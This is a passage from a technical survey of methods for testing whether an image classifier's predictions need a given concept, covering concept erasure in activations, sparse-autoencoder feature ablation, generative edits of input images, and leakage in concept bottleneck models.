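Every abductive set shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. If a pair shared none, the auditor could erase the whole contrastive set without touching the abductive one, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. The abductive sets are the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive set, and vice versa. So a concept whose erasure alone changes the prediction belongs to every abductive set, as the body does here. Canizales and colleagues use this duality to search for both kinds of set at once, since each set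 they find narrows down what the others can be.

The main obstacle is the number of checks. Confirming that ten concepts out of 300 preserve a prediction would require testing all 2²⁹⁰ ways of erasing the other 290. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotone, meaning that restoring an erased concept never makes it lose the original class. One can then erase all 290 concepts at once and run the head a single time. If the head still predicts the original class, it will also do so for every other combination, because each one only restores some of the erased concepts.

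This assumption resembles the monotonicity that Tian and Pearl need for their point formula, and it also fails because classes compete. Restoring "water" to an erased picture of a car may push the prediction towards "ship". Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on abductive sets they had found by restoring up to ten random concepts one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the model and the images. They regard this as support for the assumption, but at the lower end almost half the checks contradicted the claim that the set was enough to preserve the prediction.

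They also prove that the definition of a contrastive set does not need a monotone head. If erasing only part of a set changed the prediction, that part would be a smaller contrastive set, so for a truly minimal set it is enough to check the effect of erasing all of it. They infer that violations of monotonicity cannot affect the correctness of their algorithms for contrastive sets. That is wrong for one of their search procedures, which starts with a large set and drops one concept at a time. Suppose erasing A alone changes the prediction, erasing any two of A, B and C does not, and erasing all three does. Starting from all three, the procedure cannot drop any concept, so it returns {A, B, C} even though A was enough. Their exhaustive search avoids this error because it starts from single concepts, but they had to limit it to sets of two.

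### Three ways to erase from a set

Canizales and colleagues compared three erasure methods. Their own, Ortho, makes the smallest edit that sets the readings of the erased concepts to zero and keeps all the others:

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC.

The columns of C are the concept vectors, t lists the desired readings, and G⁺ is a generalised inverse of G. The second method, SpLiCE, rewrites the activation as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights and leaves out those for the concepts being erased. The third method is LEACE.

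The two-unit example from the start of the section shows how much the choice can matter. The SpLiCE row omits the method's rescaling and its preference for few concepts. The class must again have a logit above 1 to be predicted.

| Erasure of the first concept | Activation | First reading | Second reading | Logit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Kept |
| Single projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Lost |
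| Ortho | (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.05 | Kept |
| SpLiCE | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.2 | Kept |

SpLiCE decomposes (1, 1) into 0.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) and keeps only the second term, which is (0.75, 1). The component along (1, 0) falls only from 1 to 0.75 because (0.6, 0.8) points partly in that direction.

The experiments used CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. CLIP encoded words to produce the concept vectors, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. For ResNet18 and VGG19, Canizales and colleagues learned one linear map from the network's layer into CLIP's space and another back, so each erasure passed through both maps.

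Although the searches found hundreds or thousands of different sets, a few covered most images. In each of the four cases examined most closely, at least one erasure method needed no more than five sets to cover every image. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. For photographs of ships, "harbour" alone could preserve the prediction. Some common sets made little sense, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of cropland in CLIP.

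The coverage figures apply only to images on which erasing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction, because Canizales and colleagues excluded the rest. On the excluded images, the prediction stayed the same without any of the listed concepts, so these images would have been evidence against necessity.

Some contrastive sets also contain concepts that the image lacks. One set for ships contains "bay", which has a positive reading, and "countryside", which has a negative one. Erasure sets both readings to zero, which removes some "bay" but adds some "countryside". If the prediction then changes, the addition may be the cause. Only the concepts with positive readings can be necessary in the sense that they must be present.

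The maps also introduce errors. To check them, Canizales and colleagues trained ordinary concept classifiers in the vision model's own layer. On images with wheels, the average score for "wheels" was 0.92. It fell to 0.79 after they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapped the result back, and to 0.84 after they erased the unrelated concept "ears". This passes their check, which requires only that erasing a concept lower its score, but the erasure was not complete, and most of the concept remained. The maps were worst for VGG19, which also had the most implausible sets. They had to drop SpLiCE for VGG19 because rewriting the activation often changed the prediction before they had erased any concept.

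LEACE was fitted to 500 examples in a space of 512 dimensions, too few to estimate how all the dimensions vary together. The calculation was also so slow that the searches reported for ResNet18 and VGG19 found no abductive sets with it.

### Ablating the features of a sparse autoencoder

The features of a sparse autoencoder, like those Enkhbayar tested with knockoffs, are ready-made candidates for erasure. Each feature is a learned direction with its own coefficient. Ablating it means subtracting the coefficient times the direction, then running the rest of the network. If the feature is inactive on an input, its coefficient is zero and ablating it has no effect.

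To use this as a test for stripes, the auditor first has to decide which feature represents stripes, usually by finding the one whose direction is closest to the concept vector. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this method in a small artificial network where the true features are known. The network squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of those 22, a good autoencoder had a feature whose direction matched with a cosine of at least 0.90. But two of the matching features, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never became active when the true feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 18 features passed the threshold and three of those were inert.

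The two perfect but inert matches arose because the network had stored pairs of features as opposite ends of one axis. The autoencoder learned a single direction for each axis, and its coefficients cannot be negative, so the direction was active for only one member of the pair. An auditor who ablated that direction to test the other member would see no effect and might conclude that the network does not need that feature. But pushing the activation in the opposite direction changed the network's output for that feature strongly and specifically.

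Bal's abstract gives a much higher inert rate, up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run of the poor autoencoder and counts the closest match for all 22 features, though most of those matches were below the 0.90 threshold. The counts of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 better describe how often a match that looks good is inert. In the language model GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven matches was inert. Checking that a feature is active on inputs with the concept takes almost no work and would have caught all of these cases.

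Ablating an active feature can have little effect on the model's answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had the language model Gemma 2 complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical link to the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, linear probes correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability in only 17% to 35% of the cases where it had an effect. Multiplying the gradient by the change the ablation makes gave the correct prediction in 91% to 97%. TCAV uses the same gradient but multiplies it by a fixed direction, so it doesn't account for how much of the concept there is to remove.

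The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders from five seeds on a layer of an image network and matched their features by direction. Li then ablated a feature and, separately, its match from another seed. The pair counted as agreeing if the two changes in the network's output differed by at most half the size of the first. In the network DINOv2, 12% of pairs agreed at layer 6 and 70% at layer 11, where the autoencoders were also half as wide. In SigLIP, a second network, 41% agreed. No pairs agreed with random directions or shuffled matches, so autoencoders from different seeds do share some structure. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, most ablation results are specific to one training run of the autoencoder. An auditor should repeat the test with several seeds before attributing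 the result to the network.

### Activations the head has never met

The head computes an output for any list of numbers, including lists that no image could produce. Erasing grammatical number is an extreme case because, as Canby and colleagues point out, a noun has to be singular or plural, so no English sentence corresponds to "the boy with the keys" with the number of "boy" removed. Overwriting singular with plural avoids this problem, because "the boys with the keys" is an ordinary phrase.

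Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this difficulty. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Running the edited activation through the network determines the effect, but training did not directly constrain how the head responds to such activations. In their data, steering edits, which add a fixed direction to the activation, lay almost wholly outside the range of observed variation. This is less alarming than it sounds because they compared each edit with at most 11 prompts, and 11 points can vary in no more than 10 of the thousands of directions.

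The Pythia models provide more direct evidence that erasure can disrupt a network beyond removing the concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of the largest one, its error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. A baseline that predicts from word frequency alone has an error of 2.66, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that. Random erasure raised the error only to 0.63, so it did not reveal the problem.

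For stripes, an auditor can look for real images whose activations resemble the erased ones. A zebra without stripes looks much like a horse, and an animal classifier has probably been trained on thousands of horse images. If the erased zebra activations lie among those of pale horses, the head has been trained on similar activations, so losing the zebra label is good evidence that the prediction needed stripes. If they lie far from every real activation, the label may have changed only because the head had never received anything like them.

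## Changing the concept in the input

An auditor can also remove the stripes from the photograph itself and run the whole network on the result. This test doesn't require a concept vector or a choice of layer, and the activation that reaches the head comes from an actual image. However, removing the stripes without changing anything else in the photograph is difficult.

### The causal concept effect

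Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a network's output f(I) for an image I as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means setting the concept to present and leaving everything else unchanged, instead of picking images that already have it.

One of their examples is the effect of "male" on the class "doctor". Suppose most of the doctors in a collection of photographs are men, and the network responds only to white coats. Its average output for "doctor" will be higher on pictures of men than on pictures of women, although the person's sex has no effect on the output. The ideal edit would replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. This network's output would not change, so the causal concept effect would be zero.

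Goyal and colleagues show the same confounding with drawings of bars. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on data where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction. The causal concept effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.

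### Making the edit with a generative model

Most concepts are harder to change than the colour of a bar. For these, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. Its inference network compresses an image into a short latent vector, and its decoder generates an image from a latent vector, a class label and a concept label. Flipping the concept label while keeping the other two inputs fixed should change only the concept.

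There are two ways to use the generative model. The decoder-only version draws random latent vectors, generates each image with and without the concept, and averages the difference in the network's output. The full version starts from a real image, infers its latent vector, generates a copy with the concept flipped, and compares the network's outputs for the copy and the original.

Three of their datasets allow exact edits, which give the true effect. These are the coloured bars, a set of coloured digits, and scenes of bathrooms and showers into which they pasted a cut-out object. The table covers the bars and the scenes, and shows how often the concept (red for the bars, the object for the scenes) appeared in each class during training. "Unedited difference" is the average output on images with the concept minus the average on images without it.

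| Dataset | Concept in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Full version | Unedited difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
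| Scenes | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The decoder-only estimates are close to the true effect in every row, while the unedited difference is always too high. TCAV measures the share of slopes that are positive, so its distance from the true effect can't be compared with the other methods' errors.

The full version's estimate was only about half of the true effect in the 99% and 1% rows, and a tenth of it in the third row. This matters for testing necessity because an auditor who wants to know whether particular predictions need the concept has to edit the images that produced them. The problem is not universal, since both versions came within 0.005 of the true effect on the coloured digits. It may arise because the full version compares a real image with a generated one. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*,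 avoid that comparison by also passing the original image through their generator, with its concepts unchanged, and comparing the two generated images.

### When opposite changes cancel

The causal concept effect is an average over all images, so it can be zero even when every prediction of the class depends on the concept. Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures of dark animals and 100 of white ones, all in snow. It labels the dark animals "wolf" and the white ones "arctic fox". Without the snow, it labels the dark animals "dog" and the white ones "wolf". Half the pictures are labeled "wolf" in both cases, so the effect of snow is zero. But all 100 pictures originally labeled "wolf" lose that label when the snow is removed, so the counterfactual necessity of snow is 1.

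The causal concept effect can also be large for a concept that isn't necessary. In dataset 1, 100 images have both stripes and a mane, and 900 have neither. The stripes-or-mane network would label every image "zebra" if all of them had stripes, and 10% if none did. The causal concept effect of stripes is therefore 0.9, even though stripes aren't necessary for any of the network's zebra predictions.

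An identity from Galhotra and colleagues explains both results. For a yes-or-no concept, the share of inputs that get the class with the concept and would not get it without the concept is

P(c, y) × PN + P(not c, not y) × PS,

where PN is counterfactual necessity and PS is the probability of sufficiency. If the network's output is a plain 0 or 1, the causal concept effect is this share minus the share of inputs that respond the opposite way. For dataset 1 that gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, all of it from sufficiency. In the snow example it is 0.5 × 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.

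Opposite changes also cancel out in real networks. Dash and colleagues edited photographs of faces and ran them through a network that labels faces "attractive" or not. Adding bangs changed 10.6% of the labels. Because 5.6% of the faces gained the "attractive" label and 5.0% lost it, the net effect was only about half a percentage point. If the network originally called half of the faces attractive, about one in ten of those labels depended on the absence of bangs.

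However, the bangs may not have caused all of these changes. Mirroring the photographs changed 7.3% of the labels and brightening them changed 19.2%, because almost any edit will move some borderline faces across the threshold. Giving people black hair and pale skin changed 18.0%, slightly fewer than brightening did, but this edit differed in direction, with 94% of the changed labels going from "not attractive" to "attractive". A necessity score from edited images therefore needs a baseline from an irrelevant edit of similar size.

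The average in Goyal and colleagues' definition also differs from necessity because it measures changes in probability, which may not change the label. In one of their photographs, removing the person's glasses lowered the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40 and changed the label. The same drop from 0.99 would leave the probability at 0.51, and the label would stay the same.

### Counting the labels that are lost

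To estimate necessity, an auditor selects the inputs that have the concept and receive the class, removes the concept from each, and counts how many lose the class. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does this with StarGAN, a generator that alters a photograph to match a list of attributes. The paper explains a network that labels faces "young" or "old". Of 1,505 people without gray hair whom the network labeled young, 31.8% lost the label when StarGAN turned their hair gray. The figure was 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women. Adding glasses changed only 0.2% of the labels.

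Bjøru and colleagues call these figures probabilities of sufficiency, because gray hair was enough to change the label. When a concept has only two values, the same figure is also the probability that the original value was necessary, so 31.8% of these "young" labels depended on the person's hair not being gray. With more than two values, the two probabilities can differ, because one replacement value may change the label when another does not. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the gray-haired images were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the result.

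In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) use a pretrained generator, StyleGAN2. They train a small network to shift a latent vector so that the generated face gains or loses an attribute, and they penalise large shifts to keep the new face similar to the old one. A separate classifier detects whether the attribute has changed. The necessity score is the share of "attractive" faces that lose this label after the shift.

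On 200 generated faces, the label depended most on not increasing baldness or a moustache, and on not decreasing youth or heavy makeup. The method was also checked on a simple model with known weights, where attributes with negative weights correctly had high necessity scores when increased. Unlike counterfactual necessity, the score doesn't select only faces that have the attribute, so the score for removing makeup can include faces that had none.

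Records are easier to edit than images because each feature has its own column. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, let a search algorithm change one feature and hold the others fixed. They ask it for k different values that flip the output for each of N records, and define

necessity = number of flips found / (k × N).

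They applied this to the features ranked highest by LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring how much a feature contributes to a prediction. In a credit dataset with 20 features, none of the top three reached 50%, and they were often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three achieved almost 100%, though this comparison favours the larger group because the search could change 17 features at once.

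The score also depends on k. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so it can score at most 1/8 when k is 8, even if changing it flips the output for every record. With k = 1, the score measures only whether some value flips the output. This is much weaker than Amgoud and Cooper's local necessary reason, which requires every other value to flip it. For a concept that is either present or absent, k should be 1, and the two requirements are then the same.

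*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes how an auditor with a complete causal model of the records can calculate PN directly. The auditor draws the unobserved background conditions at random and computes the decision twice for each draw, once with nothing changed and once with the feature changed. Among the draws that reproduce the actual feature value and decision, PN is the share in which changing the feature changes the decision. In a credit decision about one applicant, PN was 0.90 for bad credit and zero for gender.

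### What else the edit may change

Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change one concept without changing any others, and they note that this fails for mutually exclusive concepts. A generative model can also break the assumption by learning the correlations in its training data. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, a model used to add a bicycle may also add a car. Alipour and colleagues treat their six attributes as independent, but their edits visibly change several at once, which they list as a drawback of the method.

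A generator is unreliable if it fails either of two checks. Goyal and colleagues first edited the class, for example by turning a 3 into an 8, which should have a large effect. On the coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. They then edited a dummy concept assigned at random, which should have no effect, and measured 0.003. A generator that passes both checks may still confuse two real concepts.

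The edited input also has to be realistic, or the label may change because the network has never seen anything like it. Dash and colleagues found that people could not distinguish their edited faces from unedited ones that had passed through the same generator. That rules out obvious traces of the edit, but not faults common to all the generated faces, and Dash and colleagues describe their method as unsuitable for deployment. Generators have improved since. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) reports edits of celebrity faces that stay closer to the original, are less distorted than those of earlier diffusion methods, and change at least as many predictions. But its method looks for the smallest edit that changes the prediction, whereas a test of necessity has to fix the concept in advance.

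Finally, the auditor has to decide whether changing a concept should also change the concepts it affects. Bjøru and colleagues compare the two options for young women without makeup whom a network had labelled "not attractive". Adding makeup while holding every other concept fixed changed 35.3% of the labels. In their causal model, makeup also makes a pointed nose and arched eyebrows more likely to appear, and when they let these features change in response, 41.0% of the labels changed. They say that the lower figure underestimates the true effect of makeup, which is correct if the question is what would have happened if the woman had worn makeup. An auditor who wants to know whether the network responds to makeup itself should use 35.3%. That figure also does not depend on the causal links in the model, some of which Bjøru and colleagues chose with the help of a language model. They concede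 that one of the links, from gender to smiling, is arguable.

### When the input and the layer disagree

Edited inputs can serve as a standard for judging tests inside the network. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews so that only the opinion of one aspect changed, such as the food or the noise. Starting from 2,299 reviews, they collected 15,089 texts, and other readers confirmed that 99% of the edits had changed the aspect as intended. They then measured how each edit changed BERT's predicted star rating and compared this with the change that several explanation methods predicted.

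INLP, the erasure method used in amnesic probing, tied for best at predicting the direction of the change across the five ratings. It was not among the best on measures that include the size of the change, and a label is lost only if the change is large enough. The best method overall was a simple baseline that swaps in a different real review with the desired opinions, and both INLP and TCAV did worse than it. Bjøru and colleagues found a similar gap on faces. When they added arched eyebrows to young women the network had not called "attractive", it gave only 3.4% of them that label, although the TCAV score was 0.995. They suggest that correlated concepts distorted the TCAV score, but a positive slope too small to change the label would give the same two numbers.

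Suppose that removing the stripes from a photograph changes the label, but erasing them from the layer does not. If the edit changed nothing else, the stripes in the picture are necessary for the prediction, and the erasure failed to block their effect. The layer may contain a second copy of the stripe information that the erasure missed. Or the encoder may already have combined the stripes with something else, as in the earlier network that passes on only whether an image has stripes or grass but not both, so the layer has no separate representation of stripes to erase. Before accepting either explanation, the auditor should check that an irrelevant edit of similar size does not change the label.

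The reverse can happen in the stripes-or-mane network. Suppose the encoder has a single unit that is 1 if the image shows stripes or a mane, and the head predicts "zebra" when that unit is 1. On dataset 1, a classifier trained to detect stripes will pick out this unit, and erasing it removes every zebra label. But if the auditor deletes the stripes from the photographs, the manes keep the unit at 1 and every label stays, so stripes are not necessary for the prediction.

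An auditor can recognise this case by running the stripes classifier on the edited photograph's activation. If the classifier still detects stripes after they have visibly been removed, the concept vector represents something broader than stripes. If it no longer detects them and the label is unchanged, the erasure probably removed something besides the stripes, or produced an activation unlike any the head received in training.

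## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM), unlike the networks tested so far, has a separate unit for each named concept. Its first part, the concept predictor, scores the image on each concept in a fixed list, and its second part, the head, predicts a class from these scores. An auditor can read the head's weight on "stripes", or overwrite the stripes score and see whether the class changes. Either method shows exactly how the head uses the unit named "stripes", but whether the result applies to stripes themselves depends on what information the unit encodes.

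### From image to concepts to class

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that mistakes a cat for a Tyrannosaurus. The concept predictor gives "two-legged" a score of 0.9, and the head predicts the dinosaur. Someone who can see four legs sets the score to 0, and the head's prediction changes to "cat". Researchers call overwriting a concept score in this way an intervention, and the ability to correct a model like this is a main reason for building a concept bottleneck model.

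A soft bottleneck passes the concept probabilities to the head, while a hard bottleneck passes only zeros and ones. Havasi and colleagues describe three ways to train a soft one. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels and never sees the predictor's scores. In sequential training, the predictor learns first and the head then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by maximising

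λ log p(concepts | image) + log p(class | image),

where a large λ favours accurate concepts and a λ near zero favours accurate classes. Hard bottlenecks use independent training.

### Reading the weights

Many bottlenecks have a linear head, in which

zebra logit = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K.

If the weight on stripes is zero, the logit depends only on the other concepts, so it is independent of stripes given those concepts. Conversely, this conditional independence implies a zero weight if the other concepts do not always determine whether stripes are present. Some combination of the other concepts then occurs both with and without stripes, and a nonzero weight would give the two cases different logits.

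The equivalence fails in dataset 1, where stripes and manes always coincide. Heads with weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 on the two concepts all produce the same logit for any given image, and conditional independence holds for stripes in all of them. The weight on stripes differs between these heads, but the training images don't favor one head over another.

A nonzero weight does not make a concept necessary. The toy head with a zebra logit of 2s + 6b and a rival at 5 has a weight of 2 on stripes, yet the body alone secures the label. In a hard bottleneck, changing stripes from 1 to 0 loses the zebra label exactly when, for some rival class r,

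(zebra's weight on stripes) − (r's weight on stripes) > (zebra logit) − (r's logit).

Whether stripes are necessary for the zebra label depends as much on their weight for a competing class, such as horse, as on their weight for zebra. If stripes have a weight of 0 for zebra and −3 for horse, removing them raises the horse logit by 3 and may change the label. Stripes can therefore be necessary for the zebra label even if their weight in the zebra formula is 0.

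An auditor can check this inequality for every image that has stripes and the zebra label. The share of these images that satisfy it is the exact counterfactual necessity of the stripes unit. With only two classes, a global claim of necessity is also easy to test. The auditor sets stripes to 0 and every other concept to whichever value favours zebra. If the head still doesn't predict zebra, no combination of concepts without stripes can produce that prediction.

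All of this describes how the head uses concepts, which can differ from how those concepts relate to the true class. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark of cartoon robots of two types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. Having knees counts against one type, so its true weight is negative. When they required the weight to be at least zero, as a practitioner with a mistaken belief about knees might, training set it to zero, and training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. That model's predictions never depend on knees, although knees help determine a robot's true type.

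### Scores that carry the class

Soft concept scores can carry information about the class beyond what the concept labels contain, which is called leakage. Havasi and colleagues describe a classifier of cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts cannot separate them. But the concept predictor can identify the animal and make the fur score slightly higher for cats and the tail score slightly higher for dogs.

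With invented numbers, let the head compute 100 × (fur − tail) and predict "cat" when the result is positive.

| Animal and intervention | Fur | Tail | Head's result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.92 | −2 | Dog |
| Dog, fur set to 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 8 | Cat |
| Cat, fur set to 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −90 | Dog |
| Either, both scores rounded | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undecided |

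The head uses only the second decimal place of the fur value, as a code for the animal. Setting the dog's fur value to 1 is a correct intervention, since dogs have fur, but it changes the prediction from dog to cat. Setting the cat's fur value to 0 removes the "cat" label, so the overwriting test misleadingly finds fur necessary for "cat". The head's large weight on fur is misleading in the same way.

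Joint training rewards this code. Lowering one score from 0.92 to 0.90 raises the concept loss by about 0.02. If a logistic function turns the head's result into a probability, raising that result from 0 (a probability of 0.5) to 2 lowers the class loss by about 0.57. Sequential training can also produce leakage, because the head learns from whatever information the scores contain. An independent head is trained only on animals with fur = 1 and tail = 1, so it cannot learn the code.

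Leakage can also make a necessary concept look unnecessary. If the "mane" score rises slightly whenever the predictor detects stripes, a head can use that score to detect stripes too. Overwriting the stripes score then leaves information about stripes in the mane score, just as an incomplete erasure leaves some of the concept behind.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured how correcting concept scores changes accuracy on the robots. A network without a bottleneck reached 88%. The table shows the accuracy of standard bottlenecks with five concept lists, before and after replacing all uncertain concept scores with the true values.

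| Concept list | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts a person would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the three automated lists, giving the models true concept values made them less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own scores to 0 or 1 and returned them to the head. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted to be present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the heads had been relying on the exact scores. This check needs no concept labels, so an auditor can run it on any soft bottleneck, and should do so before interpreting its weights.

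### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* introduced two scores based on mutual information, I, which measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) applies them to hard, soft and vector-valued concepts alike. Concept-task leakage (CTL) compares what the predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c reveal about the class y:

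CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the entropy of the class, the number of bits needed to identify it. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the excess information that concepts carry about each other. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes it as

ICL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ))).

In the cat and dog example, with equally many of each, the class has one bit of entropy. The true fur label is always 1 and gives no information about the class, but the fur score identifies the animal, so CTL is 1. The fur score also determines the tail score, so ICL is 1. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines inter-concept leakage by comparing the predicted concept with the other concept's true label rather than its score. Every animal has a tail, so the true tail label carries no information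 and this kind of leakage is zero. Values from papers with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

A low leakage score does not show that the class prediction depends on the concepts. ECBM, one of the designs Skirzyński and colleagues tested on the robots, predicts the class from an encoding of the image until someone intervenes. Its concept scores don't have to contain information about the class, so they could be free of leakage while playing no part in the prediction.

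CTL and ICL can also miss leakage that is spread over several concepts. Suppose the fur score is 0.90 or 0.92 at random, and the tail score equals it for cats and takes the other value for dogs. Neither score alone helps predict the animal or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both 0. A nonlinear head can still identify every animal by comparing the two scores. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concepts. This definition would detect the leakage here, as 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points, but the best possible accuracy is seldom known for real data.

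Estimating the information is also hard. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimate depends on which classifier is used. On real images, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that soft concepts leak more than hard ones, and that models trained for higher concept accuracy leak less. The low leakage of hard bottlenecks often came with lower class accuracy.

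### Bird bills without a bill

Even in a hard bottleneck, which passes on binary concept values instead of probabilities, the concept predictor may rely on the wrong part of the image. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained a concept predictor on photographs of 200 bird species and then edited the bill out of a picture. The model still predicted a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an all-purpose bill shape, all with high confidence. For two of these attributes, its confidence remained high even after the whole head was removed. This single example gives no error rate, but the dataset's labelling suggests an explanation. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* notes that the 112 attributes in this dataset have the same values for every bird of a species. A predictor that recognises the species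 by its wings can therefore predict the bill attributes correctly without using the bill.

Correlated concepts have a similar effect. Heidemann and colleagues generated training scenes of 3D shapes in which a torus and an icosphere, a many-sided ball, always appeared together. On new scenes where the shapes varied independently, the predictor was right about the torus 99.5% of the time but about the icosphere only 43.1% of the time. It had learned to recognize the torus and used it to predict the icosphere as well. Ordinary test images would not reveal this, because they have the same correlation as the training images.

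When the correlation between the two shapes was 0.94, giving more weight in training to scenes with only one of them raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. This method can't be used when the correlation is 1, because no scene then has only one of the shapes.

Overwriting the "bill" unit tests only whether the class depends on the unit. For the class to depend on the bird's bill, the unit must also depend on the bill in the picture. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a hummingbird that displayed several concepts, and some of those concepts' logits went up instead of down. The model still named the species correctly. An auditor should therefore edit the picture as well as the unit, and check whether the unit responds to the edit.

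### Whether leakage spoils interventions

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. Havasi and colleagues argue that a person supervising a leaky model cannot know whether a high score means the concept is present or encodes something else. They also argue that interventions erase information the head depends on.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this. Concept lists usually omit some of the image's information about the class. If "scales" is not on the list, for example, a model cannot reliably identify reptiles from the listed concepts, however well it detects them. In an experiment on the bird photographs, bottlenecks that limited leakage lost more accuracy as the concept list got shorter. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends "benign" leakage, which lets a model stay accurate without making it worse under intervention, and proposes to achieve it by minimising the model's error when all listed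 concepts have their true values.

This is a good argument for using leakage to improve accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete list of concepts explains a model without leakage no better than one with it. This is less convincing because, if the head receives only zeros and ones for the listed concepts, those values explain everything it does, even when its predictions are wrong.

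Extra capacity also does not guarantee that a model will use the missing information. In the robot benchmark, 40% of the test robots had types of feet that the human-style concept list did not cover. With every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. ECBM can pass information beyond the list, as can CEM and ProbCBM, which represent each concept by a vector, but after correction none of the three outperformed the ordinary network.

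In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) challenge the theory behind benign leakage. They study models whose head receives the concept scores and a few unlabelled units, called the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions are sufficiency, which requires the residual to hold whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts, and localisation, which requires information about each concept to stay in its own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to holding.

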